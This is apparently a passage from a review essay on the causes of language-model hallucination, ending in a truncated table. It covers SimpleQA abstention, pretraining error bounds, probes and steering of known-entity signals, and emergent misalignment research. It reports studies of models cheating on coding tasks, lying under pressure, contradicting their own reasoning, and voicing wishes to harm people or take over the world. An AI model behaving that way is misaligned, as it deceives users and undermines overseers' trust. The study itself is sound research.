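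Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost all of them and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower. The researchers also tested a simple safeguard in which four leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers were inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced their accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it.

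Their remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust its threshold to it.

Benchmarks, however, influence a model's behaviour indirectly, through developers who choose data, methods and models partly by benchmark scores, whereas a reward in training changes the model's parameters. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, states that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The argument about benchmarks explains why a habit of guessing might survive, but the experiments with rewards are better evidence that training can create one.

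### Why pretraining already produces guesses

The theoretical result of Kalai and colleagues concerns pretraining. They divide a finite set of plausible texts into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and assume that the training data contains no errors. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to texts in E. They then use the model as a judge of validity. It sees texts drawn half from the training distribution and half at random from E, and accepts a text if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|. If err_iiv is the share of texts it misjudges, then

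err ≥ 2 err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the accepted texts. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, which pretraining tends to produce.

The model gives each error that the judge accepts a probability above 1/|E|, so if the judge accepts a tenth of all errors, the model produces errors at least a tenth of the time. If the judge also rejects valid texts that make up a fifth of the training distribution, the model must give rejected texts a total probability of at least a fifth minus δ. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, since each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, and the rest falls on errors that the judge rejects. Adding the probabilities of accepted and rejected errors gives the bound. The factor of 2 appears because valid texts and errors each make up half of the judge's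 test.

Birthdays are a good example, because no pattern lets a model work out a stranger's birthday and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the others, with only one way of writing it. The training data contains N examples, and sr is the number of questions that it answers exactly once, divided by N. With at least 99% probability,

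err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With 100 million examples, 364 wrong dates and an sr of 20%, the model must err at least 18% of the time, less δ. With 10,000 examples, a more typical size for narrow fine-tuning, the third term alone is about 90% and the bound becomes empty.

Adding abstentions to the training text does not remove the problem, because the blind guess is still sometimes an answer. Suppose 70% of the birthday questions in the text are answered with a date and the rest with "I don't know". A model that knows nothing about a person minimises its expected loss by abstaining 30% of the time and spreading the other 70% over the 365 dates, nearly all of which are wrong.

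This fits what Zucchet and colleagues found, that their model began inventing facts about unfamiliar people during pretraining. Fine-tuning may therefore strengthen or weaken an existing default. It can also remove the default, because a fine-tuned model need not stay calibrated. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system never hallucinates if it answers a fixed list of questions correctly and abstains on all others. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, their co-author Santosh Vempala presented the pretraining result as proved and the grading change as a suggestion.

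### Training only on what the model knows

If training on answers beyond a model's knowledge teaches it to fabricate, removing those answers from the training data should reduce fabrication. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen 3 4B with 3,468 prompts and responses written by volunteers. Its main method, Recall Rewrite, splits each response into individual claims and asks the pretrained model five questions about each, sampling two answers per question. It keeps a claim if at least two questions produce an answer that supports it and no more than two produce one that contradicts it. Another model then rewrites the response without the claims that fail this test, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains. About 79% of the claims that required knowledge passed.

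The table shows how models trained on different versions of the data did when asked for biographies of 500 people. The numbers of unsupported claims are estimates from the published percentages.

| Training responses | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Supported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36% |
| Written by the pretrained model itself | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34% |
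| Low-confidence claims removed | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45% |
| Claims the model could not recall removed | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56% |

Recall Rewrite removed most of the unsupported claims but also half of the supported ones, mainly because the model refused to write about half of the people. Removing low-confidence claims had a smaller effect but kept almost all of the supported claims, so the benefit does not come only from refusing. Training on the model's own responses did not help, presumably because those responses contained fabrications for the model to imitate.

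These versions of the data differ in several ways, so Becker and colleagues also ran a more controlled test. They kept the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and varied only the share of known claims in the answers that required knowledge. The model refused 214 of the 500 biography requests when all of these claims were known, 13 when half were, and 4 when none were. The share of its own claims that were supported fell from 52% in the first case to about 39% in the other two.

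This resembles Kang and colleagues' experiment with random labels, because the number of refusals in training stayed the same while their relation to unfamiliar material changed. When the answers contained only known claims, the refusals were the examples most closely associated with missing knowledge. Once the answers also contained unknown claims, the model learned that it could respond to unfamiliar material by supplying details. The comparison is imperfect because answers with fewer known claims were also somewhat shorter, and Becker and colleagues ran it on only one model.

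They also tested refusal on questions with false premises or invented concepts, mixed with equal numbers of answerable ones. The table shows their results converted to refusal rates, sensitivity (d′) and threshold position (c).

| Questions | Training | Unanswerable refused | Answerable refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | Original | 57% | 12% | 1.37 | −0.52 |
| False premises | Recall Rewrite | 64% | 23% | 1.12 | −0.20 |
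| Invented concepts | Original | 44% | 12% | 1.04 | −0.67 |
| Invented concepts | Recall Rewrite | 66% | 27% | 1.05 | −0.10 |
| Real questions with invented nouns | Original | 51% | 24% | 0.72 | −0.34 |
| Real questions with invented nouns | Recall Rewrite | 79% | 47% | 0.88 | 0.37 |

The threshold rose on all three sets, while sensitivity fell on one, rose on another and hardly changed on the third. Average sensitivity stayed at about 1.0. Matching the training data to the model's knowledge therefore made the model more cautious without making it clearly better at telling which questions it could answer. These figures are only a rough guide to how well the model monitors its own knowledge, because a small model may not know the answer to an answerable question and would be right to refuse it.

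### Does the default carry over to other tasks?

The learned-default view explains well why a model might keep its knowledge but answer more of the questions it should decline to answer. It does not explain why training on new facts makes a model fail on old facts it knew well, or why, as Kaplan and colleagues found, the damage depends on how similar the new names are to the old ones. Kang and colleagues also leave open what happens with partly familiar questions, where a model can do better than a blind guess but does not know the answer.

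Their experiments also don't show a general disposition to confabulate. They drew their test questions from the same distribution as the training questions so that only familiarity would vary. A model trained on trivia might therefore have learned a habit that applies only to short trivia questions.

A defender of the view can reply that the default depends on unfamiliarity, not on the subject. If a model represents unfamiliarity in much the same way for films, towns and diseases, a response it learns to give to unfamiliar questions about one subject could appear in all of them. This is plausible, but the formula for the blind guess does not imply it. In narrow fine-tuning, the unfamiliar examples also share a subject and a format, and the loss is just as low if the model learns to guess only when all three features are present. A preference for B and C can't carry over to a biography, but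 something more abstract could, such as a tendency to supply details instead of abstaining.

Becker and colleagues offer some support for this reply, since they trained models on general requests and found changes in biographies and in answers to questions about invented concepts. The refusals even spread to tasks where missing knowledge was hardly the problem. The Recall Rewrite model refused 30 of 541 prompts on an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing. But their training data covered many subjects, which makes a general rule easier to learn than examples of one kind would.

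The GPT-4o model that learned to cheat on coding tasks is harder to explain with the learned-default view, since there is no obvious reason why cheating examples would contain more unfamiliar facts than honest ones. The view can explain why the model then made up more news only if faking a coding solution and inventing a news event are both instances of the same default, which is to produce something that looks like an answer when a real one is not available.

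## The view that hallucination is a failure of monitoring

Kang and colleagues' experiments with "I don't know" labels suggest that a model can have information about which questions are unfamiliar and not use it. According to the monitoring view, a model that makes things up often has a usable signal that it lacks the answer, but answers anyway. The fault could lie in the signal, which may be weak or misleading, or in the control step that acts on it. Researchers have looked for the signal inside models and altered it to see how behaviour changes.

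### Signals for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied how Google's Gemma 2 models process names they recognise and names they don't. At each layer, a model represents a token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. The researchers analysed these with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the activations x as a weighted sum of directions:

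x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each weight aⱼ measures how active the direction dⱼ is. For any token, most of the weights are zero, and the active directions often stand for something a person can recognise.

The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. For each direction, they calculated the share of known names on which it was active, minus the share of unknown names on which it was active. They did this separately for the four kinds of name and ranked each direction by its worst result, so a direction that worked only for films would rank low. The best known-name direction was active on LeBron James and San Francisco. The best unknown-name direction was active on "Michael Joordan" and on a Beatles song called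 "Turquoise Submarine".

To find out whether these directions affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues used steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs:

x → x + αd

where α sets the strength. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names, some of which it normally declined to answer. With the unknown-name direction added, it declined nearly all of them, and it also declined a question about a famous basketball player. With the known-name direction added, it invented details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had otherwise declined to describe. Overall, adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, but removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights reduced them a lot. The added directions were about twice as large as the activations themselves, and they had less effect on Gemma 2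 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers had found these directions in the base model, before any fine-tuning for chat, and they suggest that fine-tuning taught the chat model to use a signal that was already there. Researchers at Anthropic later described a similar arrangement in Claude, which declines to answer by default until a "known entity" feature switches the refusal off. They suggested that hallucinations often occur when the feature does this by mistake. A familiar name might have this effect even when the model has few facts to go with it, much as the name Sebastian Weisdorf misled Jacoby's students.

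### Confabulation directions

*Where Confabulation Lives* (Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, 2025) looked for a signal across a wider range of subjects. The researchers asked Llama 3 8B questions in eight categories, including law, medicine, proteins and airports. Half the questions were about real things and half about invented ones, such as the supposed English word "Brindish". They recorded the activations just before the model's first word and trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. How well the classifier worked on other categories depended on which one it was trained on. After training only on questions about celebrities, it correctly classified between 91.5% and 99% of the questions in each of the other categories, but after training only on medical questions, it did little better than chance elsewhere.

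The direction seems to reflect more than whether a name is familiar. When the researchers derived a direction from questions that need no knowledge of the thing named, such as "What is the last letter of 'Marie Curie'?", it hardly separated the original questions.

Steering with the celebrity direction changed answers in every category. When asked for the early signs of the nonexistent "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", Llama 3 normally listed headaches, numbness and tingling. Steering it away from confabulation made it reply that there was no such disorder, while steering it toward confabulation made it describe a gradual loss of movement and mental ability. Moderate steering away from confabulation left most answers about real things intact, but at extreme strengths the model denied knowing about real things too.

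A change in the threshold for answering could produce this result without any improvement in monitoring. Adding one direction to the activations for every question shifts the signal by the same amount for known and unknown things, which is equivalent to moving the threshold. Suppose the signals for real and invented things differ by four standard deviations. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 2 standard deviations above the average for invented things then cuts the share of invented things the model describes from 31% to 2%, while the share of real things it describes falls only from almost 100% to 98%. This second drop is small because Leonardo da Vinci and a made-up word are easy to tell apart. It would be much larger for questions near the edge of what the model knows.

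*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* gives another reason for caution about steering. Changing a single feature had no effect on how well a model's refusals matched its knowledge. Removing 200 features had a large effect, but checking the answers showed that the model had mostly become worse at answering. For known names, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and right answers fell from 8% to none. An intervention can therefore increase fabrication by damaging recall, without disabling any monitor.

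### Impossible questions

A model that answered wrongly while the signal was demonstrably present would be better evidence of failed control. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, came close to showing this with questions that cannot have an answer. They built pairs of maths and code prompts, one answerable and the other breaking a formal rule. For example, cot(−540°) is undefined, and the Python expression (1).startswith("1") produces an error because startswith works on text, not numbers. Models still gave answers such as 0 and True.

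Du and Hu tested 11 instruction-tuned models with between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters. In each model, they first removed the 100 main patterns of variation among answerable prompts, which mostly reflect things like topic and format. They then took the difference between the average activations for impossible prompts (μ_U) and for answerable ones (μ_A), and scaled it to length 1:

d = (μ_U − μ_A) / ‖μ_U − μ_A‖

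They used this direction, d, as a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from activations. It scored each new prompt by how closely the model's activations pointed along d before the model wrote anything. The average AUC was 0.939, so a randomly chosen impossible prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen answerable one about 94% of the time. In six base models, the average AUC on maths prompts was about 0.98, so models have this signal before instruction tuning.

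To find out why models answer anyway, Du and Hu compared the direction with the one that controls refusals of harmful requests, which they calculated by a similar subtraction from 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. The two directions are almost at right angles (average cosine 0.087, or 85°), and instruction tuning hardly changed the angle. This refusal mechanism therefore seems not to respond to the signal that a question has no answer.

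This comparison shows less than it seems to, because a model has no particular reason to treat an undefined cotangent like a dangerous request. A more relevant comparison is between the impossible prompts on which a model pointed out the problem and those it simply answered. Du and Hu also derived a direction from this difference, and its average cosine with the impossibility direction was 0.40. The signal is therefore only partly connected to whether the models point out the problem.

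Steering confirmed the connection. In Mistral 7B, adding the impossibility direction to answerable prompts made the model treat more of them as invalid, and subtracting it from impossible prompts made the model answer more of those it had previously flagged. In both cases, and for both maths and code, the share of responses that changed was 33 to 44 percentage points higher than with a random direction. The results for three other models were less consistent. In Qwen3 14B, for example, steering worked well on code but failed on maths. Du and Hu also used language models to help label the responses and did not check every label themselves.

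These results suggest that the signal is present in such cases but control fails. The information is available before the first word, the model often answers regardless, and strengthening the signal makes it more likely to object. The signal does not seem to be limited to the prompts the model objects to, although the AUC covers all the impossible prompts together. Mistral 7B flagged only about half of the impossible code prompts in the steering test. If the signal had been absent from the rest, the AUC could hardly have exceeded 0.77, but the lowest that Du and Hu found for any model was 0.84.

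The conclusion applies only to structurally impossible maths and code. The broken rule is visible in the prompt, so a model can detect it by reading carefully, without assessing its own knowledge. By contrast, nothing in the question "Where is Benedict?" shows whether the model ever learned the answer. When Du and Hu applied their method to questions about a passage that does not contain the answer, adding the direction had a weaker effect (4 to 24 points). They could not measure the effect of subtracting it, because the models already almost never pointed out that the answer was missing.

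### Errors that look like knowledge

A usable signal is harder to find for factual questions. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 factual prompts and distinguished two kinds of wrong answer. An associated error draws on a real connection in the training data, such as saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, which often appears alongside his name. An unassociated error has no such basis, such as saying that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland.

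The researchers classified the errors by blocking the flow of information from the name to the point where the model produces its answer. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, they counted the error as associated. They then measured how well various signals separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the results for Llama 3 as AUC scores, with 0.5 being chance.

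| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the model's answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned about the subject, not whether its answer is true. The last row shows that the number of visits to a Wikipedia page detects unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do, without using the model's activations. Much of what looks like a monitor of knowledge could therefore be a measure of how common a name is, which would not detect a false belief about a famous person.

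The researchers also tried to teach Llama 3 to decline. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 prompts that had led to errors, paired with refusals, and 1,000 prompts paired with its original correct answers. After training on unassociated errors, the model declined 82% of new prompts that led to such errors. But it declined only 28% of prompts that led to associated errors, compared with 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. Sensitivity (d′) was therefore about 1.5 for unassociated errors and roughly zero for associated ones. Training on associated errors instead did not solve the problem, since the model then declined only 33% of new prompts that led to associated errors and 23.5% of those that led to unassociated ones.

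If errors and correct answers produce the same signal, no threshold can separate them, so better control would not prevent associated errors. These made up 16% of Llama 3's errors overall but 29% of its errors about the most popular subjects, which users are probably more likely to ask about. Some of the similarity comes from the definition, because the researchers selected these errors for depending on the name, as correct answers do. However, interventions on other parts of the computation also affected associated errors and correct answers similarly.

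Associated errors resemble the confident mistakes that students tested by Koriat and Goldsmith made on deceptive questions. They also resemble the errors of the patients in Bern, who acted on real memories that no longer applied but mostly declined to answer questions about invented people and places. Models make associated errors and also answer questions about invented things. Their internal signals are best at detecting the second kind of error, which the Bern patients rarely made.

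### How much a weak signal can achieve

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) denies that models can track the reliability of their own representations at all. This claim is too strong, because probes detect unassociated errors well and fine-tuning readily turns the signal they detect into refusals. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue more defensibly that the signal exists but is too weak to eliminate false answers without unacceptable drawbacks.

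They distinguish calibration from discrimination. A model that is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no clue about which answers are wrong. In the studies they review, the AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones on realistic factual questions is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. If the signal is normally distributed with equal spread for both, then

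AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

which puts sensitivity between about 0.7 and 1.5.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 75 of them correctly. Yona and colleagues estimate that using abstention to reduce the wrong answers from 25 to 5 would also withhold about 39 right answers if the AUC was 0.71, and about 21 if it was 0.85. The loss becomes negligible only when the AUC reaches about 0.95. Developers are often unwilling to lose so many right answers, so they release models that answer most questions. On this account, the main fault is low sensitivity, and a low threshold for answering is a commercial response to it. Yona and colleagues would prefer models to give doubtful answers with a suitable warning. A model can do this without determining whether an answer is true, as long as its wording reflects its confidence.

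The results of Kim and colleagues are evidence for both a control problem and a signal problem. Inviting models to say "I don't know" removed most confabulations, which suggests that the models had a signal but didn't act on it without the invitation. The few confabulations that remained were hard to detect. Seven detection methods based on uncertainty missed 50% of them on average, compared with 34% of confabulations when the instructions asked only for an answer. Among uncertainty-based methods, those that used internal activations were best at detecting confabulations and those that relied on the model's wording were worst. An instruction can thus bring out a signal that is missing from the model's usual answers, but only if the model already has that signal.

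Fine-tuning may affect a model's internal signal of uncertainty as well as the threshold at which it abstains. Yona and colleagues cite growing evidence that base models represent their uncertainty well and that later training degrades this representation, leaving models more overconfident. If a developer then trained the model to abstain, its decisions about when to do so would rely on a less informative signal.

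### Tests borrowed from psychology

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, used methods from the psychology of memory to test whether six models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families could tell their own words from a user's. In each trial, the model either copied the second word of a pair that the user had supplied or made up a second word itself. It then judged where the word had come from and rated its confidence.

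When the question followed immediately, all six models identified their own words every time, which was easy because the word had just appeared. They did worse on the user's words, and one 12-billion-parameter model scored only 48% in one version of the task. Many of these errors occurred when a model had miscopied the user's word, in effect replacing it with its own before judging the source.

In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources. Without feedback, average accuracy was 76% for the user's words and 38% for the models' own, reversing the earlier advantage. Ranjan and colleagues think this agrees with Johnson's theory, in which perceived items carry richer detail. But most models had a sensitivity close to zero, meaning they could hardly tell the two sources apart. The difference in accuracy came largely from a tendency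 to attribute everything to the user. One Gemma model attributed all of its own words to the user in 376 out of 400 runs. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception, with a sensitivity of 1.6 to 2.0.

In the shorter version of the task, feedback after each answer lowered the sensitivity of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to −0.95, which means it tended to give the opposite of the right answer. It must have had information about the source to be wrong so consistently, so this is a failure of control rather than of the signal. With Llama 3.3 70B, feedback raised sensitivity from 2.0 to 2.3, but the model became more confident in its wrong judgements than in its right ones.

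These experiments are about words in a conversation, not facts from training, so they don't show whether a model can tell a learned birthplace from an invented one. They are more relevant to long conversations, in which a model could mistake its own earlier invention for something the user said. A model can also normally consult the transcript, unlike a person in a memory experiment. Ranjan and colleagues used the software's default limit on how much text the models could process, so early parts of some conversations may no longer have been available.

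*The Character of Confabulation*, a 2026 paper, borrows Kopelman's distinction between spontaneous and provoked confabulation. It analyses 200 responses to trivia questions from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that can write out its reasoning before answering. It classifies them by how spread out the model's token probabilities were, how much the model elaborated, and how far its stated confidence differed from its actual confidence. The labels agreed well with those people gave to 50 examples (κ = 0.71).

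With reasoning turned on, the model attempted every question, answering 17% correctly and confabulating on 66%, which the study divided into spontaneous (29%) and provoked (37%) confabulations. With reasoning turned off, it declined 69% of the questions and answered 3% correctly. The model had the same parameters, and therefore the same stored knowledge, in both conditions, so much of the difference must lie in how readily it answered. Reasoning probably also helped it recall or work out some answers, because the accuracy of its attempted answers rose from about 10% to 17%, whereas a lower threshold for answering would normally reduce accuracy.

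The clinical labels add little to this result. Every response in this study answered a question, so all were provoked by Kopelman's definition, and "spontaneous" here means confident and elaborate. The result also comes from one very small model, so it demonstrates a method more than it provides evidence about language models in general.

### Does the analogy hold?

A person may remember reading a fact in an atlas, but a model keeps no record of which document it learned a fact from. *Position* (2026), which argues that general AI will need a counterpart to the hippocampus, attributes hallucination to this lack of "episodic metadata". If a model has no episodes to which it could attribute its knowledge, it makes little sense to call a false answer a failure of source monitoring.

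The objection is weaker against the broader view that models fail to monitor what they know. In Johnson's theory, human memories carry no source labels either. People can also judge whether they know the capital of Australia without remembering when they learned it. Koriat and Goldsmith's students made this kind of judgment about general-knowledge questions, so they are a better comparison for a model answering trivia than someone trying to remember whether they saw a picture or imagined it.

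Within a conversation, models do have something like episodes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models have some ability to recall their earlier internal states and distinguish them from text they were given. In one test, the experimenter inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's reply, and the model disowned it as an accident. But if the experimenter also added a direction representing "bread" to the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. The model therefore seems to have used its earlier activations to judge whether the word was its own, which is a form of source monitoring. The ability was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

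The objection that the monitor may be part of the memory is harder to answer. In Gemma 2, certain attention heads that fetch facts about a name attend more strongly to names the model knows. Ferrando and colleagues found that adding the unknown-name direction reduced this attention even for known names, while adding the known-name direction increased it. The directions therefore help determine what the model recalls as well as whether it answers. When steering makes the model decline a question about a famous player, it may have stopped the model from retrieving the facts. In that case, "monitoring failure" and "memory failure" could describe the same event.

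Koriat's account of human memory suggests that the quality of monitoring can vary independently of the memory it judges, even when it draws on that same memory. Something similar is true of models. Kang and colleagues changed how selectively a model abstained by moving the "I don't know" labels, and Kim and colleagues changed how often models admitted ignorance by changing only the instructions. Monitoring can therefore vary separately from memory in a model's behaviour, even if no separate component of the network carries it out.

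A further objection is that nothing has failed when a model guesses. This is right for a base model, which is doing what pretraining rewards when it makes up a birthday, whereas a confabulating patient has lost an ability that most people have. But developers train many chat models, including Google's Gemma 2, to decline when they lack an answer. If such a model normally declines questions about unknown people but sometimes invents a biography, it is reasonable to call that a failure. The same is true of a model that abstained before narrow fine-tuning and fabricates afterwards, although it still has the signal.

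In this last case, the monitoring view and the learned-default view hardly disagree. Training on answers to unfamiliar questions teaches a model to respond to the signal of unfamiliarity by answering, and one can describe this as either a new default or a change in control. The views differ if fine-tuning changes the signal, for example by making unknown names look known, because a learned default does not require this change. The monitoring view does no better than the learned-default view at explaining why training GPT-4o to cheat on coding tasks made it invent more news.

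## The view that fine-tuning teaches dishonesty, not confabulation

A dishonest person might both cheat on a coding test and make up news, so training GPT-4o to cheat may have made it less honest in general, rather than more prone to confabulate. Most of the evidence for this view comes from research on emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

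### What kind of speaker would say this?

Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. In reply to unrelated questions, the model sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Wang and colleagues reproduced this and got a stronger effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, their model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Further training on only about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all of the effect.

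One explanation, from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), is that a model learns to simulate many kinds of speaker in pretraining, and later training selects among them. Training on a response to a request makes the model more like a character who would respond that way. Some results of this kind, known as weird generalization, are harmless. After training on archaic names for birds, a model stated that the United States has 38 states. The bird names contain no information about states, but someone who uses them probably lived in the 19th century, when the country at one point had 38.

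The idea resembles Bayes' rule, with x as the request and y as the response:

P(speaker | x, y) ∝ P(speaker) × P(y | x, speaker)

Suppose the model starts with a 98% probability that the speaker is honest and 2% that the speaker is a deceiver. If an honest speaker would make a small slip 5% of the time and a deceiver 50% of the time, seeing the slip raises the deceiver's probability to 17%. If the answer is instead so absurd that an honest speaker would give it 0.1% of the time and a deceiver 20%, the probability rises to 80%. But if the user asked for a wrong answer, both speakers would give one, and the probability stays at 2%. This agrees with the finding, which Marks and colleagues describe, that training on insecure code does not cause broad misalignment if the training prompts ask for insecure code.

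The models' internal activations also provide evidence. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after training on bad examples. They found a "toxic persona" feature that is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original model towards this feature made it misaligned, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed the misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that such training also amplified features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm in four open-weight models.

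Vetter and colleagues then traced the features to web documents, many of them about villains. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably misalign the models, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers with the same content did. This makes sense if the model is learning who is answering the user, because a story about a villain is little evidence of who that is.

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona account does not predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether that character explains everything the model does. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training also makes a model worse at keeping different characters apart. If so, some of the resulting falsehoods might come from a general breakdown rather than from a dishonest character.

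### Honesty under pressure

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues tested whether emergent misalignment includes dishonesty. They fine-tuned three open-weight models on code, maths solutions or medical advice. Each dataset had correct, subtly flawed and severely flawed versions. They then put the models in situations that encouraged them to say something false.

One of their tests was MASK, which Ren, Agarwal and colleagues designed to separate honesty from accuracy (*The MASK Benchmark*, 2025). Most of its questions come in a neutral version, which shows what the model treats as true, and a version that pressures the model to say otherwise. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that in the "provided facts" category, the model's instructions already contain the facts. For example, the instructions may state that a product is under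 investigation for harmful substances, and a customer then asks whether it is safe.

Hu and colleagues define dishonesty under pressure as

M(x_press) ≠ M(x), given that M(x) = b

where M(x) is the model's answer to the neutral question, M(x_press) is its answer under pressure, and b is its belief. If a model wrongly treats the product as safe and tells the customer so, it is inaccurate but not dishonest. If it has no belief on the matter, the definition does not apply. These tests therefore measure lying, and a model could confabulate freely about things it never learned without losing any points.

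With Llama 3.1 8B, the honesty score on provided facts was 56.9 after training on correct maths and 34.3 after training on flawed maths. For medical advice, the scores were 55.1 and 38.0. On requests for disinformation, the score was 71.2 after correct code and 36.8 after insecure code. The results for Qwen 2.5 7B were more mixed:

| Training data | Provided facts | Disinformation | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
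| None | 58.8 | 44.1 | 50.0 |
| Correct code | 43.1 | 44.8 | 12.5 |
| Severely flawed code | 53.3 | 48.0 | 6.3 |
| Correct maths | 62.8 | 47.2 | 9.4 |
| Severely flawed maths | 36.5 | 46.4 | 2.1 |
| Correct medical advice | 74.5 | 85.6 | 14.6 |
| Severely flawed medical advice | 32.5 | 98.4 | 9.4 |

Training on flawed maths or medical advice made the model much less honest about provided facts, but training on flawed code left it more honest than training on correct code did. On disinformation, the model trained on dangerous medical advice was almost perfectly honest. This is unexpected if fine-tuning taught the model to lie, and perhaps the model had stopped writing the kind of text the prompts requested.

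The statistics category is the most relevant to confabulation because it tests whether a model invents or manipulates figures. Most of the drop in this score occurred with any fine-tuning, whether the data was correct or flawed. Correct data lowered the score from 50 to between 9 and 15, and flawed data lowered it by only another 5 to 7 points.

Hu and colleagues also used DeceptionBench, which checks whether a model's final answer contradicts its own written reasoning. In one case, a model reasoned that an advertising plan was unethical and then endorsed it. Llama's deception rate was 22% after fine-tuning on correct medical advice, 29% after subtly flawed advice and 34% after severely flawed advice. With code, however, the rate was higher after the subtly flawed version than after the severely flawed one (32% against 27%). The test has only about 180 questions, so a difference of five points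 is about nine answers.

Small amounts of bad data also had an effect. Hu and colleagues mixed flawed medical advice into 10,000 ordinary instructions and responses. With a share of 1%, Qwen 2.5 7B was about a quarter less honest on provided facts than it had been before any fine-tuning. Ordinary data alone raised Llama's honesty score from 47.8 to 62.8, but the score was only 50.4 with 1% bad advice and 43.1 with 2%. Llama's deception rate, however, showed no clear increase until the share reached 30%, and at 50% it was almost back to the level for ordinary data.

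In another experiment, they trained Llama on conversations that simulated users had rated highly. Its deception rate was 28% when none of these users were biased, 31% when a tenth were, and 37% when all were.

### Five levels of wrongness

Insecure code and dangerous medical advice are harmful as well as wrong, so these results do not show whether the harm or the error makes a model dishonest. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues separated the two by using harmless wrong answers about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They suspected that the dishonesty depends on how strongly the model disbelieves the answers it is trained on.

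The researchers instructed a model to answer questions incorrectly, then had it rewrite each answer three times to make it more wrong. Another model rated every answer for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. A level 1 solution gave 110 for a sum whose correct answer was 108. When asked where to see the Eiffel Tower, the model answered Madrid at level 1, London at level 3, and floating in the Gulf of Mexico at level 5. Before fine-tuning, the researchers removed the instructions to be wrong, so the training data contained only questions and answers.

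They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B separately on each level, then asked it unrelated questions, including those Betley and colleagues used. In maths, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme. In all four subjects, the less the model had believed the training answers before fine-tuning, the more misaligned it became. They measured belief by the probability the model gave those answers compared with the correct answer. The correlations were stronger than 0.8 on the Betley questions and 0.7 on a second set. General knowledge and ability changed little, so damaged memory is an unlikely explanation.

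Absurdity is harder to rule out as an explanation. Someone who puts the Eiffel Tower in the Gulf of Mexico is probably joking or mocking the question, and the model may have learned from that tone rather than from its own disbelief. Wang and colleagues found that training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong advice, the opposite of what we would expect if only disbelief mattered. But their misalignment score excluded satirical and absurd answers, which models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more often. The advice in their training data was also harmful, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.

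Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then used three methods to find out what the fine-tuned models treated as true.

| Measure | Result after fine-tuning on wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Answers in the model's own words | About as wrong as the training answers |
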